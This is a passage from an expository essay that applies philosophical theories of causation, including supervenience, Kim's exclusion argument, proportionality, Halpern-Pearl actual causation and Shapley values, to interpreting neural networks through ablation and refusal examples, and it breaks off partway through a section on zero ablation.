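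Global supervenience suits properties that depend on a thing's surroundings, such as being the only lit lamp in the house. Two identical electric lamps in different houses, both on, can differ in this respect if an oil lamp is also burning in one of the houses. The property therefore doesn't supervene strongly on the lamp's own state, but it does supervene globally on the states and positions of all lamps. What a neuron represents probably depends on its surroundings too. The same activation could stand for different things in two networks, depending on which inputs produce it and what later layers do with it.

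Strong supervenience implies global supervenience. The reverse can fail when A includes properties that depend on surroundings and B does not. Philosophers can usually fix this by adding the relevant relations to B. For a neural network, that means including the connections in the basis along with the activations.

### What the formula leaves open

In 1984 Kim wrote strong supervenience in symbols, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Supervenience* lists with the other definitions:

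□∀x ∀F∈A [Fx → ∃G∈B (Gx & □∀y (Gy → Fy))]

The box means "necessarily", ∀ means "for every", ∃ means "there is at least one" and the arrow means "if … then". The formula means that, necessarily, anything with a property F from the set A also has some property G from the set B, and necessarily anything with G has F.

This formula is slightly stronger than the slogan. In the earlier network, two components each add 0.6 and the model refuses when the total is more than 1. Whether the model refuses supervenes on the two contributions, but neither alone guarantees a refusal, so the formula is true of this case only if B also includes the combined property of having both contributions. Philosophers therefore usually let B contain any combination of its members formed with "and", "or", "not", "every" and "some".

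The formula implies that every instance of F has a sufficient basis G, but not that every instance has the same one. The G for a lit desk may be a switched-on electric lamp on Monday and a burning oil lamp on Tuesday.

G can also include parts that contribute nothing to F. Suppose that anything with G has F, and let H be any other property. Anything with both G and H then has F, so "G and H" is also a sufficient basis for F. If an electric lamp is enough to light a desk, then so is the lamp together with a paperweight, and so is the complete physical state of the room.

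The same thing happens inside a network. In the earlier example, the activation (2, 0, 1) measures 2 along the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8), and the model refuses when the measurement is more than 1. All three numbers together are a sufficient basis for the measurement being more than 1. But the second number is idle because its weight is zero, so (2, 50, 1) would give the same measurement. The third number adds 0.8, but without it the measurement would still be 1.2 and the model would still refuse. If activations cannot be negative, "the first number is 2" is a sufficient basis alone. The formula is true whichever basis one picks, so it doesn't show whether the third number helped to produce the refusal.

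Removing every unnecessary part from a basis would exclude the paperweight, but it wouldn't settle cases of overdetermination, because each of two lit lamps is already a basis with no unnecessary parts.

Supervenience is only a pattern of variation, and according to the encyclopedia, such a pattern leaves open why it holds. Even a dualist like Descartes, who thinks that minds are not physical, can accept that the laws of nature rule out a mental difference without a physical one. And a property that everything must have, such as being identical to itself, supervenes on any property, including being an antique, because two things can never differ in it. A researcher who shows that refusals supervene on a layer's activations has therefore shown that the responsible activity is somewhere in that layer or affects it, but not which activity it is.

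### Kim's exclusion argument

So far the candidate causes have been different parts of the basis. Kim's exclusion argument concerns the choice between the basis and the property it realises. If the basis is already enough for an effect, it is unclear what is left for the property to cause.

List and Menzies discuss the argument in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, using a monkey experiment by Richard Andersen and colleagues at Caltech. Andersen's group recorded individual neurons in a brain area that encodes plans to reach. A program used the firing rates to predict, with 67.5% accuracy, which of eight targets a monkey would reach for. Many different sequences of firing give the same average rate, so one intention can have many neural realisers. Suppose a monkey intends to reach for a piece of fruit, a particular firing pattern realises that intention,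 and the monkey reaches. The question is whether the intention or the firing pattern caused the reach.

Kim's argument, in a simplified form, has four premises:

1. *Supervenience.* Whenever a creature has a mental property, it has a physical property that guarantees it.
2. *Distinctness.* The mental property is not identical to that physical property.
3. *Closure.* Any physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
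4. *Exclusion.* If a property is causally sufficient for an effect, no distinct property that supervenes on it causes that effect.

Suppose that the intention causes the reach. The reach is a physical event, so by closure it has a sufficient physical cause, which Kim takes to be the firing pattern that realises the intention. Distinctness implies that the intention is not this firing pattern, and exclusion then implies that the intention does not cause the reach, which contradicts the supposition.

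*Defending the Piggyback Principle against Shapiro and Sober's Empirical Approach* (Baltimore 2010) states the supervenience premise in the same form as the formula above. However, the formula guarantees a basis sufficient for the *intention*, while the argument requires one sufficient for the *reach*. One firing pattern is plausibly sufficient for both, but this is an extra assumption.

Putnam and Fodor supplied the main reason for believing in distinctness, and nearly all physicalists accept closure. Kim's opponents, the *nonreductive physicalists*, hold that mental properties supervene on physical ones, are not identical to them and still have effects, so they have to reject exclusion. Kim gave up distinctness instead. If a mental property is identical to a physical property, there is only one candidate for the cause.

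The argument for exclusion is that it would be extraordinary for every human action to have two sufficient causes. Kim made an exception for genuine overdetermination, such as when two members of a firing squad hit a victim at once. List and Menzies note a difference between that case and a property and its basis. We can ask whether the victim would have died if only one marksman had fired, but a neural firing pattern cannot occur without the intention it realises. So even if this is duplication, it involves no coincidence that needs explaining. Some philosophers, whom *Experiments on Causal Exclusion* calls "conciliationists", conclude that the property and its basis both cause the effect and that this is harmless.

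Exclusion would also rule out many causes that we ordinarily accept. McDonnell, in *Causal Exclusion and the Limits of Proportionality*, observes that the same reasoning threatens blood type as a cause of resistance to malaria and acidity as a cause of corrosion, because only fundamental physical properties would be causes. It would equally threaten the claim that a "harmful request" representation caused a refusal, since the exact activations that realised the representation were sufficient for the refusal. If exclusion is true, the representation and the activations are rival candidates rather than one cause described in two ways, and it is wrong to say that the representation caused the refusal.

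### The pigeon and the scarlet triangle

Stephen Yablo answered Kim in 1992 with the case of Sophie, a pigeon trained to peck at red things and nothing else. An experimenter shows Sophie a triangle that is scarlet, a particular shade of red, and she pecks. The triangle's being scarlet was enough for the peck, so by exclusion its being red was not a cause. That seems absurd, since Sophie was trained to peck at anything red.

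Red is a *determinable* and scarlet is one of its *determinates*, meaning a specific way of being red. As *Determining the mental to physical relationship* explains, Yablo argued that a determinable and its determinate do not compete to be the cause. If mental properties are related to brain states as red is to scarlet, then mental properties and brain states don't compete either.

He went further and argued that red is the better candidate, because a cause should be proportional to its effect, meaning specific enough to bring it about but no more specific than that. The test for proportionality is whether one property "screens off" another from an effect, which it does if the effect would still have occurred with the first property present and the second absent. A proportional cause screens off all of its determinates, and none of its determinables screens it off.

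Red passes the test. If the triangle had been red but not scarlet, Sophie would still have pecked, so red screens off scarlet. If it had been coloured but not red, she would not have pecked, so "coloured" does not screen off red. Scarlet fails because red screens it off. Citing scarlet as the cause also misleadingly suggests that Sophie would have ignored a crimson triangle.

Brain states may not be determinates of mental properties. *Crimson brain, red mind* (2008) argues that they fail three conditions for being determinates. One condition is that determinates of the same determinable exclude each other. A surface that is scarlet all over cannot also be crimson all over, but two realisers of one mental property can occur together, just as both lamps on the two-lamp desk can be on. This objection damages Yablo's account of why the mental and the physical don't compete. It does less harm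 to proportionality, which other philosophers have restated without determinables.

### Changing a property without changing its basis

In *Downward Causation and Levels*, James Woodward says that X causes Y when some possible intervention on X would reliably be followed by a change in Y. A high-level property has many realisers, so telling someone to change the property doesn't specify which realiser to use. Woodward therefore requires that all or almost all of the realisers have the same effect on Y. He calls such effects "realization-independent".

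The temperature of a gas satisfies the requirement, because the pressure is almost exactly the same whichever arrangement of molecules realises a given temperature. Total cholesterol fails it. Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines pointed out in 2004 that one can raise total cholesterol by raising either of two kinds of cholesterol with different effects on the heart, so raising it has no single effect. A feature in a network could fail in the same way if researchers gave one label to several activity patterns that affect later layers differently.

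This account also bears on how to test whether a high-level property causes anything. To test whether a barometer's needle causes storms, we hold the air pressure fixed, push the needle and see that no storm follows. The pressure was a *confounder*, a separate factor that both moved the needle and brought on the storm. Kim's question about what the property adds to its basis seems to call for a similar test, in which we hold the basis fixed, change the property and see whether the effect changes.

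Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober objected in 2007 that no such test is possible, because a property that supervenes on a basis cannot change while the basis stays the same. Since the test cannot produce a result either way, it gives no reason to think that the property has no effects. Shapiro and Sober took as their model the biologist August Weismann, who used experiments to argue that changes to a parent's body do not affect its offspring. They thought that anyone who claims that a property has no effects should have similar experimental evidence.

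Woodward's *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* (2011) likewise attributes the exclusion argument to mistakes about what to hold fixed. *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems* (Woodward, 2022) adds that an intervention on a high-level property changes its realiser at the same time, and that the realiser is not a confounder. For example, a researcher who weakens a direction in a network should expect the neurons that make it up to change, and gains nothing by trying to hold them fixed. A separate feature that tends to be active on the same inputs is more like the air pressure, so the researcher does have to control for it.

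Kim's defenders have a reply based on Woodward's original 2003 definition, which requires the experimenter to hold fixed all variables that are not on the path from cause to effect. Michael Baumgartner argued that these include the physical basis, in which case high-level properties never count as causes. Woodward answered in 2015 with a revised definition for models whose variables are not independent of each other. In *Mental causation, interventionism, and probabilistic supervenience*, Gebharter and Sekatskaya (2024) build what they consider the strongest exclusion argument in Woodward's own terms, then propose a way to overcome it.

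Shapiro and Sober's point seems right, and it removes one bad reason for denying that high-level properties are causes. But it doesn't show that they are causes, or settle whether the property, the realiser or both should count as the cause in a given case.

### When the higher-level property makes the difference

List and Menzies offer an exact answer. In their account a property F causes a property G if F *makes a difference* to G, which requires two things:

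- in the closest situations in which F is present, G is present;
- in the closest situations in which F is absent, G is absent.

"Closest" means most similar to the actual situation in the respects that matter. The presence condition rules out causes that are too vague, and the absence condition rules out causes that are too specific. In their example, a drug comes in doses of 0, 50, 100, 150 and 200 milligrams and cures a patient at 150 or more. A patient takes 150 and recovers. "A dose above 50" fails the presence condition, because 100 would not have cured the patient. "A dose of exactly 150" fails the absence condition, because 200 would also have cured the patient. "A dose of at least 150" satisfies both. Yablo's proportionality thus follows from the idea that causes make a difference, without appealing to determinables.

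In David Lewis's standard theory of counterfactuals, the actual situation is closer to itself than any other situation is. This makes the presence condition trivially true whenever F and G both occur. To avoid this, List and Menzies let other situations tie with the actual one for closest, so G must also occur in those where F does.

They then ask when a property M and its realiser N can both make a difference to an effect B. Suppose that M does. The answer depends on what happens in those closest situations without N in which M is still present, because something else realises it:

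- If B is absent in all of them, N makes a difference too, and M and N are both causes. List and Menzies call the link between M and B *realization-sensitive*.
- If B is present in at least one of them, N does not make a difference, and M is a cause while N is not. The link is *realization-insensitive*, and the case is one of "downwards exclusion".

To see how this works, return to the model that refuses when its activation measures more than 1 along the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8). Let M be "the measurement is more than 1", let N be the exact activation (2, 0, 1), and let B be the refusal. Suppose that there are two close alternatives to what happened:

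| Activation | Measurement | Does the model refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 1), the actual one | 2.0 | Yes |
| (1, 0, 1) | 1.4 | Yes |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0.8 | No |

The model refuses in both situations with M and complies in the one without it, so M makes a difference. N does not, because the model still refuses without N at (1, 0, 1). The high-level property M is therefore the cause and its exact realiser N is not, which is the opposite of Kim's conclusion.

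The result changes if later layers ignore the direction and produce a refusal only when the first number is at least 2. The model then complies at (1, 0, 1) although M is present, so M fails the presence condition. The narrower property "the first number is at least 2" makes the difference instead. List and Menzies call this "upwards exclusion". Similarly, if a pigeon has learned to peck only at crimson targets, a target's being red is too general to be the cause of its pecking.

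The result also changes if we keep the original network but judge (1, 0, 1) too remote to consider. The only close alternative is then (0, 0, 1), where N and M are both absent and the model complies, so both now make a difference. The result therefore depends partly on what we think might easily have happened instead. An experimenter who removes a component also has to choose an alternative when deciding what to put in its place.

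List and Menzies conclude that exclusion is true of some systems and false of others, and that each system has to be investigated to find out which. They expect downwards exclusion to be typical of psychology and similar sciences, because scientists who make claims about high-level causes normally expect those claims to hold when the physical details change, much as geneticists expect their causal claims to hold when social conventions change. This is a reason to think that high-level causes are common where such sciences succeed. It is weaker support for treating a newly found feature in a network as a high-level cause, because nobody yet knows which changes in detail its effects would persist through.

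### What remains in dispute

Kim would not have accepted the terms of this reply, because he held that causation is one thing generating or producing another, which is a stronger relation than making a difference. List and Menzies respond that he never explained what production is. They consider Woodward's suggestion that a cause produces an effect if the effect would follow under a wide range of background conditions. By that standard, a man who takes a contraceptive pill produces his own failure to get pregnant. The example is a good objection to Woodward's suggestion, but Kim could agree and say that the pill does not produce that outcome. The disagreement about the nature of causation therefore remains, and much of the disagreement about exclusion depends on it.

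Another objection is that downwards exclusion contradicts closure. If the firing pattern is not a cause of the monkey's reach, a physical event seems to lack a physical cause. Weslake, in *Difference-making, Closure, and Exclusion*, distinguishes two easily confused principles. On the first, a *sufficient* basis excludes the property it realises from being a cause. On the second, a property and its basis never both *make a difference*. McDonnell reports Weslake's reply that the firing pattern can be sufficient for the reach without making a difference to it. Downwards exclusion is then compatible with closure if closure requires only sufficient physical causes.

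McDonnell's own objection is that proportionality makes too many ordinary statements false. "Socrates' drinking hemlock caused him to die" seems plainly true. But proportionality implies that hemlock is too specific, because another poison would also have killed him, so the cause was his drinking poison. It also implies that a dog's bark did not wake the baby, because any loud noise would have. List and Menzies could answer that no other poison was close at hand, in which case hemlock did make a difference. But they assume that a crimson triangle was close at hand in the story of Sophie, and that isn't stated either. Our judgements about these cases seem unlikely to depend on details that nobody has supplied.

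Woodward, whose theory inspired theirs, also rejects the strict version. He does not regard proportionality as necessary for causation, so he sees no downwards exclusion, and both the intention and the firing pattern can be causes. McDonnell prefers to treat proportionality as a guide to good explanations. On that view it is true that scarlet caused Sophie's peck, but "red" explains more. This position is attractive and fits how researchers choose between describing a direction and listing its neurons. But as McDonnell acknowledges, it leaves Kim's opponents unable to use proportionality to refute his argument, because the argument concerns what causes what rather than which explanations are better.

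McDonnell's hardest case involves a backup. Suzy throws a rock and breaks a window. If she had not, Billy would have thrown it, and he never misses. Almost everyone agrees that Suzy's throw broke the window. But the window would have broken without her throw, so her throw fails the absence condition. "A child's throw" passes, because either child could have supplied one. List and Menzies set cases with backups aside as a complication, yet networks may contain many of them. Suppose a signal for violence produces a refusal, but if it had not, a signal for fraud would have become active and produced one. "Some signal of harm was active" then passes both conditions, and "the violence signal was active" does not. The broader description is good for predicting when the model will refuse, but an investigator can't use it to find out which of the two signals produced this refusal.

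## Causation when several causes are each enough

Philosophers and computer scientists have spent half a century looking for a general test that identifies Suzy's throw as the cause of the broken window, even though Billy would have broken it if she hadn't. Most of their proposals involve changing one thing while holding certain others fixed and seeing whether the outcome changes, but they differ in what they hold fixed.

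### Lewis's test

In 1973 David Lewis proposed that one event causally depends on another if the first would not have occurred without the second. Lawyers call this the "but-for" test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains that when we imagine the absence of a cause, Lewis has us keep the past as it was and remove only the event itself. This rules out arguing that if a barometer's needle had not moved, the air pressure would not have fallen and there would have been no storm. Ablation follows the same rule because it leaves the input and the earlier layers unchanged.

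Lewis knew that a cause can fail this test. Suppose two assassins aim at a dictator. The first fires and kills him, and the second holds his fire because he sees her shoot. If she had not fired, the second assassin would have killed the dictator, so the death does not depend on her shot. Lewis therefore looked for a chain of dependence. Once the bullet is in the air, the second assassin has stood down, so the death depends on the bullet's flight, which depends on the first assassin's shot. No such chain connects the second assassin to the death.

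The remedy fails if Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Billy's arrives a moment after Suzy's has shattered it. Billy's rock is on its way the whole time Suzy's is in the air, so the shattering doesn't depend on her rock at any point in its flight. Philosophers call this *late* preemption, because nothing stops the backup process until the effect has occurred.

One could reply that without Suzy's throw the bottle would have shattered slightly later, which would have been a different event. Lewis resisted this because it makes almost anything that affects an event's timing a cause of it. If a large dinner made a man die more slowly from poison, the dinner would be a cause of his death. Yet in 2000 Lewis adopted a related theory, in which a cause influences whether, when or how its effect occurs. Small changes to Suzy's throw change how the bottle shatters, but small changes to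 Billy's do not. Critics objected that this theory still counts too many things as causes. Interpretability researchers face a similar problem when they measure how far an intervention shifts the probability of an output, since many components will shift it a little.

If two rocks hit a bottle at the same time and each is enough to shatter it, the shattering is overdetermined and doesn't depend on either throw alone. Lewis thought such cases were poor tests of a theory of causation, because people have no clear opinion about them. That may be a fair reason to set them aside when explaining our everyday concept of causation, but an investigator who finds two features that are each enough to produce a model's behaviour still has to describe them.

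### Mackie's INUS conditions

*Causes and Conditions* (Mackie, 1965) analyses causes in terms of sufficient conditions. In its example, experts blame a house fire on a short circuit. The short circuit was not necessary for a fire, since an overturned oil stove could also have started one. It was not sufficient either, since the fire also needed flammable material nearby and the absence of a good sprinkler in the right place. But the short circuit and these other conditions were sufficient together, and the others would not have been sufficient without it. Mackie called such a factor an INUS condition, an *insufficient* but *necessary* part of a set of conditions that is itself *unnecessary* but *sufficient*.

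In symbols, the fire occurs exactly when

(A and X) or Y

where A is the short circuit, X is everything else that it needed, and Y covers all the other ways for a fire to start. Mackie suggested that someone who says "A caused the fire" usually implies four things:

- A is at least an INUS condition (it may even be enough without X, or there may be no Y);
- A was present;
- X was present;
- none of the alternatives in Y was fully present, except any that include A.

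The requirement that the alternatives be absent separates preemption from overdetermination. Suppose a man's condition at four o'clock guarantees a stroke at 4.55 and death at five, but an unrelated heart attack at 4.50 kills him at five instead. If the heart attack prevented the stroke, the conditions for death by stroke were never complete, so the heart attack caused his death. If a firing squad puts two bullets through a man's heart simultaneously, two sufficient sets of conditions are complete, so neither bullet counts as a cause. Mackie was content with this result. He thought our ordinary concept of a cause does not deal clearly with such cases, and that we are free to add a rule that counts each bullet.

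One of Mackie's examples suggests looking for a common cause when two components duplicate each other. A cricket team's wicket-keeper, who is also a good batsman, gets injured. He cannot bat, and his substitute drops a vital catch. Either misfortune alone would have lost the match, but the injury led to both, so the team would have won if he hadn't been injured. Likewise, if one early feature in a network activates two later components that are each enough to produce a refusal, removing either component alone doesn't prevent the refusal, but removing the early feature does.

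### Two units that are each enough

In 2001 Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition that leaves less to judgement. It defines an *actual cause*, meaning a cause of a particular event, using a causal model, which consists of variables and equations for how they depend on each other. A neural network already has this form. To intervene on a variable, one replaces its equation with a fixed value and recalculates the other variables.

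Take a network whose output *y* is 1 if unit *a* or unit *b* is on, so *y* = max(*a*, *b*). Both units are on for the input in question.

| Experiment | *a* | *b* | *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual run | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Remove *a* | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Remove *b* | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Remove both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing either unit alone leaves *y* unchanged, but removing both changes it. From a blank state in which both units are off, switching on either one is enough to produce the original *y*. Removing *a* from the actual run produces the same state as switching on *b* from the blank one, so finding that *a* is unnecessary is the same as finding that *b* is sufficient. Neither unit is a cause on Lewis's test, nor on Mackie's analysis, which rules out each unit because the other was present.

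The Halpern–Pearl definition has three conditions. The cause and the effect must both have occurred. Some change to the cause must change the effect while we hold certain other variables at chosen values. And the cause must contain nothing superfluous, so "dropping a match and sneezing" is not a cause of a fire.

The versions of the definition differ in which values we may choose. In the original, we may hold other variables at values they did not have, provided that the supposed cause still produces the effect in those circumstances. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, permits only the values that they actually had. In the modified version, X = x satisfies the second condition for an outcome φ if there is another value x′, and a set W of other variables with actual values w, such that

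[X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ

This means that φ does not occur when we set X to x′ and hold W at w.

Under the original definition, *a* is a cause of *y* = 1 because, if we hold *b* at 0, *y* turns on and off with *a*. By the same reasoning, *b* is also a cause. Under the modified definition, we may hold *b* only at 1, and *y* then stays on whatever we do to *a*. So only the pair is a cause, and Halpern calls each unit "part of" a cause.

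*Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) explains the original verdict with a forest fire that lightning and an arsonist's match were each enough to start. We can see the match's effect only by considering a situation without lightning. This explanation seems reasonable, but the original definition also counts each as a cause by itself when the wood is so wet that the fire needs both. The modified definition distinguishes the two fires by counting each as a cause by itself only when the fire needs both.

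Considering situations that did not occur can also lead a definition to count something as a cause when it isn't. Suppose one man loads a second man's gun, the second never shoots, and a third kills a prisoner with his own gun. The original definition counts the loading as a cause of death, because it would have mattered if the second man had shot and the third had not. The equivalent mistake in a network would be to count a feature as a cause of the output when its only path to the output was blocked. Halpern and Pearl amended the definition in 2005 to exclude this case, and the later modified definition also excludes it.

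Halpern knows of no convincing way to prove that a definition of causation is right, and aims only to show that his is useful. For reporting on a network, the modified definition's result seems more useful than the original's. Readers can infer from "the pair caused the output" that removing one unit would not have prevented it, but they cannot infer this from "*a* was a cause".

### Dividing the credit

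The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised the *Shapley value* for sharing the gains of cooperation. To calculate it for a model's units, we start with every unit off, turn the units on one at a time, and record how much each one changes the output. A unit's Shapley value is the average change it makes over all possible orders.

| Order | *a* adds | *b* adds |
|---|---|---|
| *a*, then *b* | 1 | 0 |
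| *b*, then *a* | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The two values add up to 1, which is the whole change in *y*. The Shapley value is good at showing that both units can matter, which removing one unit at a time did not show because each removal had an effect of zero.

The Shapley value is less good at showing how the two units matter. If *y* came on only when both units were on, whichever unit we added first would contribute 0 and the other would contribute 1, so averaging over the two orders would again give each unit one half. Two units that are each enough therefore get the same scores as two units that are both necessary. To prevent the output, an engineer would have to disable both units in the first case but only one in the second.

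A measure that Hana Chockler and Halpern proposed in 2004 does distinguish these cases. Halpern (2014) explains in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* that a cause's *degree of responsibility* is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the effect depends on it. When either unit is enough, we have to switch off *b* before *y* depends on *a*, so N is 1 and the degree is 1/2. When both are necessary, N is 0 and each unit has a degree of 1. These degrees need not add up to 1. If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote was decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. Their Shapley values, which do add up to 1, would be 1/11 each.

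The value of one half is not a probability that *a* produced the output, because we already know every activation and connection in the two-unit network. Uncertainty does affect a person's degree of *blame*, which is his expected responsibility given what he knows. In Halpern's example of a firing squad, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one rifle has live bullets, and none of the marksmen knows which. The man with that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each man's degree of blame is 1/10. That fraction reflects the marksmen's ignorance, which examining the rifles would remove.

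### When one unit is a backup

In a modified version of the network, *b* fires only when *a* is off, so *b* = 1 − *a*. The output *y* is still 1 if either unit is on. In the actual run, *a* is on, *b* is off and *y* is 1. If we remove *a*, *b* comes on and *y* stays at 1, so the simple test again finds no effect.

The remedy is to hold *b* at its actual value, 0, while removing *a*. Then *y* falls to 0, which shows that *a* was the cause. Both the original and the modified definitions give this result. *b* did not fire, so its firing cannot be a cause. In the lamp example, this is like disconnecting the sensor that would have switched on the electric lamp and then putting out the oil lamp, which leaves the page dark.

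Shapley values can miss this difference. If we add *a* and leave *b* free to respond, *a* contributes 1 in one order and nothing in the other, as before. Both units therefore score one half, although *b* did nothing. If "adding" *b* instead means setting it to the value it had in the actual run, *b* always contributes 0 and *a* scores 1. Anyone reporting a component's Shapley value should therefore state which calculation produced it.

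Preemption is mainly a practical problem in a neural network, because a researcher who knows about the backup can record its activation, hold it at that value and repeat the test. Overdetermination remains a puzzle even for someone who knows everything about the network, because the theories disagree about what to call two causes that both operated.

Holding variables fixed can also create a problem, as a railway example from Ned Hall shows. An engineer flips a switch that sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left, and the tracks rejoin before the station. The flip doesn't seem to be a cause of the train's arrival. But suppose the model has separate variables for whether the train takes the right-hand track and whether it takes the left. If we hold "the train takes the left-hand track" at its actual value, false, and undo the flip, the train takes neither track and never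 arrives, so the flip counts as a cause. Halpern replies that we should disregard this situation because it is abnormal for a train not to follow the switch.

It is just as abnormal for *b* to stay off when *a* is off, and we relied on that situation to get the right answer in that case. In a network, an early unit may only select which of two equivalent components produces an output. Removing the early unit while holding the unused component off would stop the output, so the test would wrongly classify the early unit as a cause of the output.

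### How the choice of model affects the answer

These tests also depend on which variables the researcher includes. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* warns that we get the right verdict about Suzy and Billy only with an appropriate model. A model with variables only for the two throws and the shattering has the same equation as the first two-unit network, so it can't distinguish the children's roles. We also need variables for whose rock hit the bottle.

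Extra variables can also create a difference between causes that seemed equal. Halpern returns to the forest fire in which lightning and a match were each enough, and adds a variable for "match but no lightning". The fire now occurs if there is lightning or this new variable is true. With both sources present, the variable is false. If we hold it at false and remove the lightning, there is no fire, so the lightning is a cause and the match is not, even though nothing about the forest has changed. Halpern considers this a feature of the definition, since whoever adds that variable evidently cares whether the fire was due to lightning.

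A network's wiring restricts this freedom to choose variables when the variables are neurons, but restricts it less when they are entries in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. If the dictionary had entries for *a* and *b*, the pair would count as the cause, but if it had entries for *a* and "*b* without *a*", *a* would count as the cause.

Which events count as causes can also depend on which alternatives were possible. In *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, Dyrkolbotn (2017) imagines that Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison while Julie gives him a whole one. If Julie could have given nothing, the modified definition counts her as the cause and excludes Jane, because Bob would have survived Jane's half dose. If Julie could only have given half a dose instead, the two halves would still have killed him, so the definition counts the two women's doses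 together as the cause. Dyrkolbotn sees no reason why Jane's role should depend on options that Julie did not take.

The choice of how to ablate a component can have the same effect. Suppose a model refuses when a total exceeds 1, an attention head adds 0.6 and an MLP block adds 1.2. Setting the MLP block's contribution to zero leaves 0.6 and stops the refusal, so the MLP block is the cause and the head is not. But if the researcher replaces the block's contribution with an average value of 0.6, the total is 1.2 and the refusal continues. The researcher now has to change both components to stop it, so the head becomes part of the cause. Dyrkolbotn would count the head either way, because it contributed to the total, and would treat a possible cause as preempted only if there were independent evidence for it. That is a sensible default for a network, because a researcher can usually check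 whether one component suppressed another.

### Redundant causes in neural networks

Lewis could set overdetermination aside partly because it is rare in everyday life. Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that redundancy is common in neural networks. The many neurons in a layer act at the same time, and some are likely to have similar effects on later layers. Engineers can also delete parts of a trained network, or train a smaller one to imitate it, without much loss of performance.

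Most causal methods in interpretability change one component at a time, so they may miss redundant causes. In Mueller's example, two neurons both excite a third whose response levels off. Suppose either neuron alone raises the response to 0.9 and the two together raise it to 1. Removing one lowers the response by only 0.1, so a researcher who ignores effects smaller than 0.2 would discard both neurons, although together they account for the whole response.

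Mueller considers the reply that missing a few components is acceptable if it keeps the search manageable. But networks may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, and the method would then systematically miss the more redundant kinds. Another reply is that causes in networks come in degrees, so a redundant cause should still have some small effect. However, researchers usually end by applying a threshold to decide which components belong to a circuit.

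This reply is still partly persuasive. Mueller acknowledges that in 2024 nobody had shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that several causes of one effect usually add up, which makes each of them detectable. But how many causes a study misses depends partly on what it measures. In the earlier example, where two components add 1.2 and 1.5 to a total of 2.7, removing either one lowers the total but the model still refuses, so a researcher who records only whether it refuses will not notice the loss.

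The evidence for preemption was stronger because researchers had already found attention heads that take over when others fail. Mueller writes that removing the active component would reveal it and that only the backup would stay hidden. This is true if the backup compensates for only part of the loss. If it compensates fully, as *b* does, removing *a* doesn't change the output, and both stay hidden.

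Testing every combination of components would solve the problem but is impractical, because 1,000 components form 499,500 pairs and vastly more sets of three or more. Mueller suggests using greedy searches, which build up a set one component at a time, and testing on more varied inputs. A neuron for geographical terms and one for political terms, for example, might seem interchangeable on questions about countries but behave differently on other questions.

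Mueller also recommends ablating active components and injecting high activations into inactive ones. A component would count as a cause if either experiment had the expected effect. This would find more of the components that *can* produce a behaviour, but it would also count the idle backup *b*, because switching *b* on from a blank state produces the output. A researcher who wants to know what was responsible on a particular input would then have to exclude the components that were inactive on that input.

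Mueller discusses an alternative to counterfactual theories, in which a cause transfers a conserved quantity to its effect. This resembles Kim's idea that causes produce their effects. Such a theory could distinguish the rock that hits the bottle from the one that misses, but it is unclear what the conserved quantity would be in a transformer. Mueller keeps the counterfactual approach, largely because researchers can change any activation in a network and observe the result, which is rarely possible elsewhere.

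### The boulder and the hiker

Lewis defined causation by chains of dependence, which makes it *transitive*: if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. Another of Hall's examples puts this in doubt. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who notices it, ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but it sounds wrong to say that the boulder caused the hiker to survive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis insisted that it did. He thought we resist this because we confuse what boulders generally do with what this one did.

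Whoever is right about causation, *dependence* is not transitive, since the hiker would have survived without the boulder. A network can have the same structure. Suppose feature A raises feature B by 1, B raises the output by 1, and A also lowers the output by 1 through another path. Removing A lowers B but leaves the output unchanged, because A's two effects on the output cancel.

Mueller expects such failures to be common. According to Halpern (2016), they cannot occur if every path from A to the output passes through B and A can bring about any value of B. A single neuron is unlikely to meet these conditions, because signals can usually bypass it. The whole residual stream is closer to being a bottleneck, but it is much harder to interpret. Arrows from A to B and from B to the output in a circuit diagram are therefore weak evidence that A affects the output.

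A researcher who keeps only the components that affect the output may then fail to learn how an important feature arises. Mueller illustrates this with Pythia 70M, a small language model. Marks and colleagues had traced how it predicts "4" after items 1, 2 and 3 in a numbered list. They found two mechanisms working together, one that promotes the next item in a sequence and one that copies earlier elements of the list. The first relied on a "succession" feature in layer 3, but their circuit contained nothing leading into that feature.

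Mueller reran the method, this time looking for components that affected the succession feature's own activation rather than the prediction. The new circuit contained features for particular numbers in layer 0, features for sequences of numbers in layer 1 and features for increasing sequences in layer 2. A parallel path led from features for commas to features for comma-separated lists of numbers. These inputs suggested that the succession feature responds mainly to numbers, and less to other ordered series.

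This is a single case, and Mueller labelled the features by hand. It shows that a search aimed at the output can miss the steps that build a feature, but not that the search missed a redundant cause. The wider search also found features of doubtful relevance, including one for numbered citations, which may have appeared only because the text sample contained many citations of that kind.

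## Removing and replacing components to test responsibility

A component of a neural network outputs numbers on every run, so a researcher can remove its contribution only by replacing those numbers with others. The result depends on which numbers the researcher chooses and on how the rest of the network responds to them.

### Zeros, averages and values from other inputs

*Zero ablation* is the simplest choice, but zero has no special meaning inside a network. Suppose a neuron outputs 5.1 when a question is about Paris and 4.9 when it is about Stockholm. Later layers may rely on getting about 5 from it. Setting it to zero removes that steady signal and could change the answer a lot, even though the neuron's output barely depends on the city.

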